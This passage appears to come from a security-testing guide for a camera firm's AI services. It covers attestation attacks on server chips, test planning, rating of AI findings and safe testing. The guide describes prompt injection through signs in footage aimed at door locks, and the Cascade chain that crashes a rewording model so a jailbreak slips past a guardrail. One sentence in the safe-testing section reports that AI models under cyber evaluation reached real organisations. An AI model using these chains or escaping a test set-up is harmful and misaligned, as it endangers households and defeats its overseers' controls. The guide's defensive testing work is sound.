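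Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. Google says the phone uses attestation and encryption to connect to a sealed part of Google's cloud that even its staff can't see into. An outsider can test whether a phone refuses a server with an unlisted measurement, but can't inspect the servers' hardware.

Attestation can also protect a model sent outside its developer's systems. The camera firm might want to send its larger detector to the shops' recorders without letting shop owners copy it. The firm would then require each recorder to show that it is running approved software before giving it the key to the weights.

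Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) recommends checking both the machine and the components it loads, because either can be compromised even if the other is sound. Attestation covers the machine, and provenance, a signed record of where and how a component was built, covers the model, its settings and any documents it retrieves.

Microsoft also recommends treating the release as a lease that the recorder has to renew with fresh evidence. If a lease lasts seven days, a recorder that somebody tampers with just after renewal could keep using the detector for almost a week. A one-hour lease would cut that to under an hour, but the detector would stop whenever the shop lost its internet connection for longer than an hour. For sites without a connection, Microsoft advises running local checks and postponing risky operations that the hardware can't protect.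 Ending a lease can't recover weights that somebody has already copied.

The guidance describes a design and reports no tests of it, so the firm has to find out for itself whether its version works.

### Testing the check

| Test | What the team does | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | Starts a recorder with an earlier release that the firm signed but has since fixed | No key, even though the signature is valid |
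| Replayed statement | Records a valid statement and sends it in reply to a new request | No key, because the random number is wrong |
| Borrowed statement | Makes an altered recorder pass on the statement of an unaltered one | The altered recorder can't decrypt the key |
| Error during the check | Blocks the checking service, damages a certificate or lets the request time out | No key and no data |
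| Changed model | Swaps the detector for a harmless altered copy | The check fails |
| Changed setting | Raises the confidence needed for an alert to 0.99 | The check fails |

The error test matters because an attacker on the network can often cause an error on purpose. A device that skips the check after a timeout has no protection from that attacker. The team should run the same test on the cameras and the phone app, and make sure neither sends data to an ordinary server when the protected server fails the check.

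The last two tests check whether the measurement leaves anything out. A recorder may measure its operating system and runtime at start-up but load the detector later. Anyone who can replace the detector file would then still get a matching measurement. The measurement could just as easily omit settings. With the alert threshold at 0.99, the recorder would run the approved software and detector but miss most burglars.

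Old software is a problem because its signature stays valid after someone finds a flaw in it. The usual remedy is to require a minimum version number. AMD's chips support this by deriving the signing key from a secret in the chip and the version of its security firmware, so old firmware can't sign as a newer version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, a 2026 study, describes a software-only way to extract that secret from AMD's Milan generation of server processors. Somebody with the secret could calculate the key for a newer version and sign a statement that the machine is up to date. The machine would still pass the version test, so the firm also needs to follow published research on the chips it accepts.

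### How attestation has failed

The TEE.fail attack, which researchers disclosed in October 2025, steals a signing key by watching a server's memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the rest of the machine. Its second-hand parts cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system.

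The memory encryption in these servers always turns the same value at the same address into the same encrypted data. An observer can't read the value but can tell when it appears again. When the processor signs a statement, a secret number determines which entries it reads from a table. The attackers recorded the encrypted form of each entry and watched which ones the processor read. If the table has 16 entries, each read reveals four bits, so 64 reads would reveal a 256-bit number. The signing key can be calculated from that number and the finished signature.

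The machine the researchers attacked had Intel's "UpToDate" status, meaning that it had every available security update. With its key, they could sign any statement without using a protected machine. They also passed off an attestation from an Nvidia GPU in another computer as their own, which let them run AI workloads without protection while appearing to have it. This is the borrowed statement attack from the table, and it worked on real software.

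The newer DDRop attack uses even cheaper equipment, an interposer board that costs under $200 according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The board makes the memory ignore chosen writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access. On Intel machines, the researchers used DDRop to overwrite the measurement, which would let an attacker's machine pass as a trusted one. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports a more limited effect on AMD machines.

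Other attacks need no physical access. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes one that researchers at ETH Zurich found against AMD's EPYC server processors. When the server starts, a security processor writes a table that records who may use each page of memory. An attacker who controls the start-up firmware can redirect those writes so that they never reach the table. The machine's protection then shows as on, but the cloud provider's software can change protected memory and forge attestation statements. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers reported a 100% success rate.

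Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about the flaw in August 2025, and AMD acknowledged it. Researchers have since found related attacks. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes one that sends the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. XCA reports that another, BreakFAST, forged attestation every time on two more recent AMD processors. These attacks are a serious problem for confidential computing, whose main purpose is to protect customers from the provider's own software.

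GPUs and other accelerators often depend on the same processors. *SoK: Analysis of Accelerator TEE Designs* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, NDSS 2026) reviewed 51 designs for protected accelerators. Of these, 42 relied heavily on the processor's own trusted execution environment, so a flaw there could affect the accelerator too. Most lacked something essential for correct attestation, and many didn't encrypt memory, which leaves them open to physical attacks. But nearly all of the designs came from research, so these counts don't show how common the gaps are in products on sale.

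### A data centre and a shop's back room

Chip makers exclude physical attacks from what their protection is meant to stop. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that, for this reason, AMD plans no fix for TEE.fail. Intel and AMD took the same position on DDRop, according to SC Media. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel also said it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

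The exclusion has exceptions. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that required physical access, which AMD fixed in December 2025 as an extra precaution.

The position is reasonable for a well-run data centre. Guards and locked doors keep strangers out, records show who entered, and a provider would risk its business by attaching interposers to customers' machines. It is less convincing when customers use attestation to avoid trusting the provider. Chuang and colleagues found this gap in blockchain services that let anyone join with their own hardware, wherever it is, as long as it presents a valid statement.

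A shop's recorder is much more exposed. The owner, the staff, the cleaner and the installer can all be alone with it, and the firm wants to protect its detector from the owner, among others. None of them would have to break in to fit an interposer. The published attacks targeted server processors, so they may not work on a recorder's cheaper chip, but that chip may not offer confidential computing at all.

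The firm can test whether the chip makers' assumption holds at each site. It asks the cloud provider for its entry records and asks whether technicians ever work alone. With the owners' permission, it also sends someone the staff don't know, posing as an installer, to ten shops and counts how often that person gets half an hour alone with the recorder. If this happens in even a few shops, physical attacks belong in the firm's plans for recorders.

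After TEE.fail, some services began to check that a machine is in a known data centre, or to accept only listed chips. These checks help the firm with its cloud detector, because a key stolen from a machine elsewhere would no longer be enough. They do little for the recorders, because the chip in the back room would itself be on the list. A seal or a switch that detects an open case would make tampering riskier, but an owner has plenty of time to get around both.

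Attestation is still worth having on the recorders, because it stops people who can change only the software. But the firm should keep its most valuable detector in the cloud and send shops only one it could accept losing. The shop's own footage doesn't need the same protection from the owner, who is already entitled to see it and so has no reason to attack the machine to get it.

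## Choosing the tests, rating the findings and reporting them

The camera firm doesn't have the resources to run every test in every setting, and many would be pointless. For instance, nobody outside the provider can attach a probe to the chips that run the cloud model. The firm has to choose its tests, decide which findings to fix first, and report the findings in enough detail for others to judge them.

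### Which tests fit which setting

In the table below, "essential" means a team testing its own product should normally run the test. "Useful" means whether to run it depends on the product. "Not applicable" means the attack has no target in that setting or only the provider can run the test.

| Test method | Microcontroller | Phone, PC or browser | Own server | Shared cloud | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
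| Copying the model file | Essential: buyers hold the chip | Essential: anyone can download the app | Useful: few people can reach the file | Not applicable: the provider holds the file | Essential: the device holds a model |
| Loading an altered model | Essential: a bad update reaches every device | Essential: attackers can rebuild apps | Essential: model files can run code | Useful: if customers upload models | Essential: either half could change |
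| Copying through answers | Useful: the file is usually easier to get | Useful: the file is usually easier to get | Useful: if outsiders can send queries | Essential: the main route to a private model | Useful: for the cloud half |
| Leakage and fault tests | Useful: if one device exposes many | Useful: if keys or prompts are sensitive | Useful: if outsiders can get near it | Not applicable: customers can't touch the hardware | Useful: for the device half |
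| Accelerator's access to memory | Useful: if other software can run | Essential: apps share the accelerator | Useful: if users run their own programs | Not applicable: only the provider can check | Useful: for the device half |
| Altered pictures and patches | Essential: strangers control the view | Useful: users mostly choose the pictures | Essential: if public cameras feed it | Useful: if it reads strangers' pictures | Essential: two models can fail |
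| Slow or costly inputs | Essential: deadlines and batteries | Useful: the harm mostly stays on one device | Essential: one user can block the rest | Useful: the provider limits the load | Essential: routing can flood the cloud |
| Prompt injection | Not applicable: language models rarely fit | Essential: strangers write the text | Essential: it reads shared documents | Essential: it reaches private data | Essential: text crosses between halves |
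| Exposure, versions and settings | Useful: if it offers network services | Useful: some PCs run model servers | Essential: nobody else will check | Useful: for the customer's own settings | Essential: two update schedules |
| Separation between customers | Not applicable: one owner | Useful: apps may share a GPU | Useful: departments may share a cache | Essential: strangers share machines | Essential: for the cloud half |
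| Packet sizes and timing | Not applicable: no streamed answers | Not applicable: answers stay on the device | Useful: if answers leave the building | Essential: if the subjects are private | Essential: if the subjects are private |
| Routing, fallback and attestation | Not applicable: no hand-over | Not applicable: no hand-over | Useful: if a supplier protects its model | Useful: if the provider offers attestation | Essential: the hand-over is the target |

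The rows about pictures or text apply only to models that take them as input. A team's own map should override the table. For example, leakage tests are listed in the table as only "useful" for most microcontrollers, but a company that makes fingerprint readers might well consider them essential.

### Spending 40 tester-days

Suppose the firm can pay for 40 tester-days, or two weeks of work for four people. The second column of figures shows how the plan would change if the cloud model could also unlock customers' doors.

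| Work | Days now | Days with door locks |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the map against the running system | 3 | 3 |
| Cloud model and footage store | 8 | 6 |
| Camera keys, uploads, updates and debug ports | 6 | 6 |
| Detector: altered pictures, slow inputs and walks past a camera | 6 | 3 |
| Summariser and phone app | 4 | 2 |
| Recorders, the firm's own servers and diagnostic logs | 4 | 2 |
| Household cache and packet sizes | 2 | 0 |
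| Door commands | 0 | 9 |
| End-to-end scenarios | 3 | 5 |
| Retesting fixes and writing the report | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 40 |

The largest share goes to the cloud model because it tops the firm's ranked map. The team should start there with the direct test of the footage store's ownership check, which takes only a few hours.

This plan doesn't test whether the detector's chip leaks weights through radiation, whether damaged model files can crash a recorder, or how many queries somebody would need to imitate the cloud model. The firm also has to rely on what the provider says about data left on shared GPUs. These gaps seem acceptable for now, because the first three mainly threaten the firm's own property or one shop at a time, and the firm can't test the fourth on the provider's machines.

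Letting the model control door locks would change the priorities. Text on a sign outside a house could already spoil the model's answer about one household's footage. If the model can also open the door, a burglar might use such a sign to get in, and a software update can't undo a break-in.

The team should spend the first of the nine days allotted to door commands testing ordinary use. OWASP advises confirming that controls work under normal conditions before attacking them, since otherwise a tester can't tell a control that an attack defeated from one that never worked. The team then sends forbidden commands to the lock service, bypassing the model. After that, it attacks through the chat and through signs in the footage, testing single messages and long conversations separately because an attack that fails in the first message may succeed by the tenth. If the owner has to approve each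 unlocking, the team also tests whether urgent wording or a long series of requests gets people to approve without reading.

The firm should first ask whether the model needs this power. ETSI's European standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs to function. A model that can lock doors but not unlock them would be much less dangerous and might satisfy most customers.

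The second plan also drops the household cache and packet tests, which the first table marks as essential for a cloud service. The old risks remain when a new one appears, so increasing the budget would be better than reallocating it this way.

### Why the standard severity score fits badly

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a flaw from 0 to 10. The assessor records how an attacker reaches the flaw, what privileges the attack needs, whether a user has to do something, and how much the attack harms confidentiality, integrity and availability.

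Severity scoring works reasonably well for a memory flaw in a model loader, because the same file triggers the same error on every affected version and a patch removes it. A prompt injection that works 3% of the time is harder to score. CVSS version 4.0 has a field for attacks that may need several attempts, but it has only two values, so this injection can get the same score as one that works 60% of the time. Even at a 3% success rate, an attacker who sends the injection to 10,000 households could expect about 300 successes.

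Different methods can also give the same threat different ratings. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated threats to language model systems with CVSS 3.1 and with OWASP's general risk rating, and OWASP's rating was usually higher. The two methods consider different factors. For example, OWASP's includes whether anyone could trace the attack to a person, while CVSS 3.1 includes whether the harm spreads to other systems. The review also found that most types of jailbreak (text that gets a model to break its safety rules) received the same impact and likelihood values, so the scores are little help in deciding which to fix first.

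*SkillVetBench* (2026) compared CVSS 4.0 with an AI-specific score on "skills", add-on packages that tell an AI agent how to do a task. On CVSS, prompt injection flaws averaged only 3.57 and data exposure flaws 1.84. A language model judge still marked the data exposure cases as suspicious, because their instructions could lead an agent to send data out. *SkillVetBench* presents this as a strength of the judge, but a disagreement between two methods doesn't show which one is right. The AI-specific score also gave skills with no known issue an average of 1.00 out of 3 on one of its dimensions, while CVSS gave them zero.

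### Current proposals for rating AI findings

OWASP's AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents now at version 0.8, starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds to it according to what the agent can do. The assessor gives ten properties a value of 0, 0.5 or 1: autonomy, tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identities, work with other agents, and self-modification. If *B* is the CVSS score and *F* is the sum of the ten values, the final score is

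(*B* + (10 − *B*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*.

*T* is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* is 1 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong.

Suppose a customer can get the firm's cloud model to open another household's clip, and the flaw has a CVSS score of 6.0. Control through natural language counts as 1, and autonomy, context, unpredictability, opacity and memory count as 0.5 each. The model's tools count as 0 because they are read-only, as do the remaining factors, so *F* is 3.5. With a working demonstration and no mitigation, the score is 6.0 + 4.0 × 0.35 × 0.97, or about 7.4, which is "high".

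If the model could unlock doors, autonomy and tools would both rise to 1 and *F* would be 5. The score would increase only to 7.9, which is still "high". To reflect the danger of an open door, the assessor would also have to raise the CVSS part of the score, which in version 4.0 includes harm to other systems.

The formula does not include a measured success rate. An unpredictable agent scores slightly higher than a predictable one, even though the attack may work less often on it. The factor for strong mitigation is 0.67, which limits scores to 6.7, so even a flaw with a CVSS score of 10 becomes "medium". OWASP says this value is provisional and comes from consensus among the designers, and it tells assessors to assume weak mitigation unless they can show otherwise.

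AIVSS is more useful as a list of questions than as a source of exact numbers. OWASP itself advises against averaging the scores or ranking findings within the same severity band. It also says that when a finding has a low CVSS score but a high final score, limiting the agent will probably help more than patching the original flaw.

Microsoft rates flaws by class instead of by formula. It added AI flaws to its severity guide in August 2023 (Microsoft, 2023) and now rates a prompt injection mainly by its result. An injection that steals another user's data without that user doing anything is "critical", while one that needs a click is "important". For model theft, Microsoft considers how confidential the model is, so copying a public model is a "low" severity flaw. It doesn't count extracting a service's system prompt (its standing instructions) as a vulnerability. The classes are quick to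 apply, but they don't include a success rate either, though Microsoft says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

Repeatability does matter in OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, which pays outsiders for reports. An attack that uses third-party text to hijack a user's agent must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. That threshold is a sensible way to keep out lucky results when strangers send in many reports. It would be a dangerous rule for deciding what to fix, because it would exclude the attack that works 3% of the time and has 300 victims.

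### Rating two findings side by side

The firm can avoid much of this trouble by reporting four facts about each finding instead of combining them into one number. The results in this table are invented.

| | Device finding | Cloud finding |
|---|---|---|
| What the testers did | Read an upload key that all cameras share | Got the cloud model to open another household's clip |
| Access | Physical, with one bought camera | Query, with an ordinary account |
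| Reach | Up to 200,000 cameras | Every household with stored footage |
| Repeatability | Worked on 5 of 5 cameras, and the key then works every time | Worked in 9 of 300 attempts, or 3%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 5.6% |
| Time to fix | Months, for a new key in each camera | Days, for an ownership check in the store |
| Rating | High | Critical |

The cloud finding gets the higher rating even though the attack works far less often. A customer can retry without penalty, and one success exposes private footage, whereas the key lets an attacker add forged clips but not see real ones. If the service blocked an account after three failed attempts, the low success rate would be more reassuring, at least until the attacker opened more accounts.

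The firm should fix the cloud model first, but it should start work on the keys the same day because they will take a long time to fix. Meanwhile, it can have the cloud reject clips that arrive from an unexpected network or at an impossible rate.

### Why separate tests miss combined attacks

A component can pass its own tests and still fail to protect the system when another part breaks. In *Cascade*, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026) attacked a chat system made up of three models. One rewords each request, a second (the guardrail) blocks harmful requests, and the third writes the answer. A jailbreak often depends on exact wording, so the rewording would normally disrupt it, and the guardrail would block many of the jailbreaks that survived.

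The combined attack begins with an ordinary software flaw that crashes the rewording model. Designers often make this step optional, so requests skip it after the crash. A memory error then makes the guardrail misclassify the request, and the jailbreak reaches the last model unaltered. A team that tested the parts separately might have reported a minor crash, an unlikely hardware fault and a jailbreak that the product blocks.

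Banerjee and colleagues give success rates between 57% and 77% for the combination. They calculated these figures by multiplying the success rates of the separate steps, took the rates for the memory error from earlier studies, and left out the chance that the crash fails. Multiplying is correct only if the steps are independent. If two steps each work on 82% of the same set of requests, multiplying gives 67%, but the share on which both work could be anywhere from 64% to 82%. The attacker must also know the system's design and run a program on the same hardware. The study is good evidence that such paths exist, but only weak evidence of how often they would succeed.

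The camera firm's map contains a similar combination. It lists forged clips and written instructions in footage separately, but someone with the shared key could upload a forged clip that contains a written instruction, and could do this remotely for thousands of households. If door locks are involved, this could become the most serious entry on the map.

The team can build end-to-end scenarios in five steps:

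1. Choose a harm, such as a stranger seeing a household's footage.
2. Work backwards and write down what each step of the attack needs.
3. Keep the chains in which one step gives the attacker better access or a longer reach for the next.
4. Replace steps that are expensive or unsafe. The team can give the tester a camera key instead of extracting one, or switch off a filter instead of crashing it.
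5. Run the whole chain, and record where it stopped and whether anybody noticed.

An attack tree, a diagram that splits an attacker's goal into smaller ones, helps with the second step. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break* (2026) draws one for an attacker who wants to alter diagnoses through an AI medical assistant. The attacker first has to control what reaches the model, for which the tree lists five routes, and then deliver a hostile instruction directly or indirectly. Some of the routes depend on ordinary software flaws, which a team that tests only prompts would miss. The paper scores each path with the exploitability part of CVSS, so its scores have the same problem with success rates.

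Step 4 saves a lot of time but makes the result conditional. If the tester received the key, the report has to state that the chain works for someone who already has one. Switching off a component is also a good test. For example, when the footage store's ownership check is unavailable, the store should refuse every request instead of granting them all.

### What a report must contain

A reader can't judge a finding from the words "prompt injection possible", or a clean result from "no problems found". The entry for the cloud finding could look like this:

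| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | App release, system prompt, provider's model name and version, and the date of each run |
| Settings | Production filters, tools and permissions, with the same randomness setting as in production |
| Access level | Query access through one ordinary test account |
| Attempts | 300 different texts, each sent once |
| Success criterion | The secret title of a clip in a second test household appears in anything that leaves the system |
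| Result | 9 successes, with the texts and full logs attached |
| Ordinary requests | 98 of 100 answered correctly under the same settings |
| Detection | No alert during the run |
| Tests not run | Conversations longer than ten messages, languages other than English, and attacks adapted to the filters |

The team should write the success criterion before the first run. If it decides afterwards, it may count an odd but harmless answer as a success or explain away a real one. The detection entry can also affect what the team does about a successful attack, because OWASP allows a team to accept one if an alert and a quick response would limit the harm enough. However, OWASP warns against dismissing a result with severe consequences just because it is rare.

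Testers can easily leave the tests they didn't run out of a report, especially after a clean result. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* describes a chatbot that passed its tests against known attacks. Two days after launch, a user extracted its secret instructions with a variation that wasn't in the test set. NVISO doesn't name the team, so the story is only an illustration, but a reader of that team's report would have needed to know which kinds of attack the set covered. OWASP recommends deciding on the minimum coverage in advance, including which parts of the system to test, how deeply and with how many attacks.

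The firm should send findings about a supplier's model or software to that supplier. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that the probabilistic behaviour of AI systems makes their flaws harder to classify, report and fix. A supplier might reject a finding because the attack succeeds too rarely, so the firm should also take its own steps to limit the damage.

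### What forces a retest

A test result describes one version of a system. These changes should trigger new tests:

| Change | What to repeat first |
|---|---|
| New weights | Altered pictures or prompt injection, with newly adapted attacks |
| New quantisation | Comparison with the original model, and attacks on the converted file |
| New runtime or driver | Model loading, memory and speed tests, and leakage tests if the model is valuable |
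| New tool or permission | Direct tests of the tool's limits, then every end-to-end scenario that could reach it |
| Provider update | The small daily test set, then cache separation and adapted attacks if the results change |

Even a small edit to the system prompt can remove the sentence that made the model refuse an attack. ETSI requires developers and operators to review the threats whenever they add or update a setting, and recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version with its own security tests.

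The firm doesn't have to repeat all 40 days for every release. It can keep the successful attacks from earlier rounds, run them automatically on each new version, and reserve the adapted attacks for the changes in the table. It should also repeat the main tests at fixed intervals, because attackers improve even when the product stays the same.

### Testing safely

In 2026, several AI laboratories disclosed that models undergoing cyber evaluations had reached real organisations through misconfigured test set-ups. A team that uses an AI agent as its attacker should therefore run it on an isolated network and check the isolation from inside before the test. The check should cover name lookups, software downloads and connections through approved services as well as ordinary web requests. Someone not running the test should watch the network traffic and be able to cut the connection.

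The team needs written permission from everyone whose systems it touches. The permission should name the systems, the methods, the dates and a person to call when something goes wrong. The firm can authorise attacks on its own app and servers, but not on the cloud provider's machines or a shop's recorder. Microsoft, for example, requires anyone who tests its systems to follow its rules of engagement, and tells researchers in its Copilot bounty programme to avoid harming customers' data or privacy and to avoid disrupting the service.

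Testers should use only accounts and households they created. The planted clip title lets them prove, without seeing a real customer's clip, that one household can reach another's footage. If they come across real data anyway, they should stop, record only what they need to describe the fault, and report it. They should test door commands on a lock fixed to a workbench, since a successful attack on a real door would leave a house unlocked.

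### What the law and the standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. NVISO summarises the security part as resilience against people who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance without permission. This includes resilience to poisoned training data or models, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. Article 15 doesn't set a maximum attack success rate, so a company has to justify the level it considers appropriate.

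These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them from August 2026, the starting date given in older guides. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the law took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 15. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards for how providers can comply.

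A detector that only labels something "person" probably isn't a high-risk system, though the firm should get legal advice before relying on that. Adding face recognition could make it high-risk, and the firm would then want test records that go back further than the month before the deadline.

ETSI's standard is more specific about testing. ETSI adopted it in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. Its provisions use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations:

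| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Developers make sure that every released model and system has had security testing | Developers check whether outputs reveal private parts of the model or its training data |
| Before deployment | Operators test the system with the developers' support | Both use independent testers with relevant skills |
| Models from elsewhere | The team repeats evaluations on released models it plans to use | Developers share their test findings with operators |
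| Flaws and updates | Developers and operators publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities | Developers test major updates as new versions |

The camera firm is both a developer and an operator under these definitions, because it creates its detector and puts somebody else's language model into service. It can't meet the requirement in the second row by citing the provider's tests. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding, and it doesn't specify how many attacks to try or what success rate is acceptable.

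OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is also voluntary. It lists security requirements that a team can check one by one, so it complements the AI Testing Guide, which describes how to test. NVISO maps its tests to AISVS and to MITRE ATLAS. The camera firm could likewise add a column to its map for the AISVS requirement that matches each entry. If a requirement has no matching entry, the team may have forgotten to map something, though an entry may still matter even if AISVS doesn't cover it.
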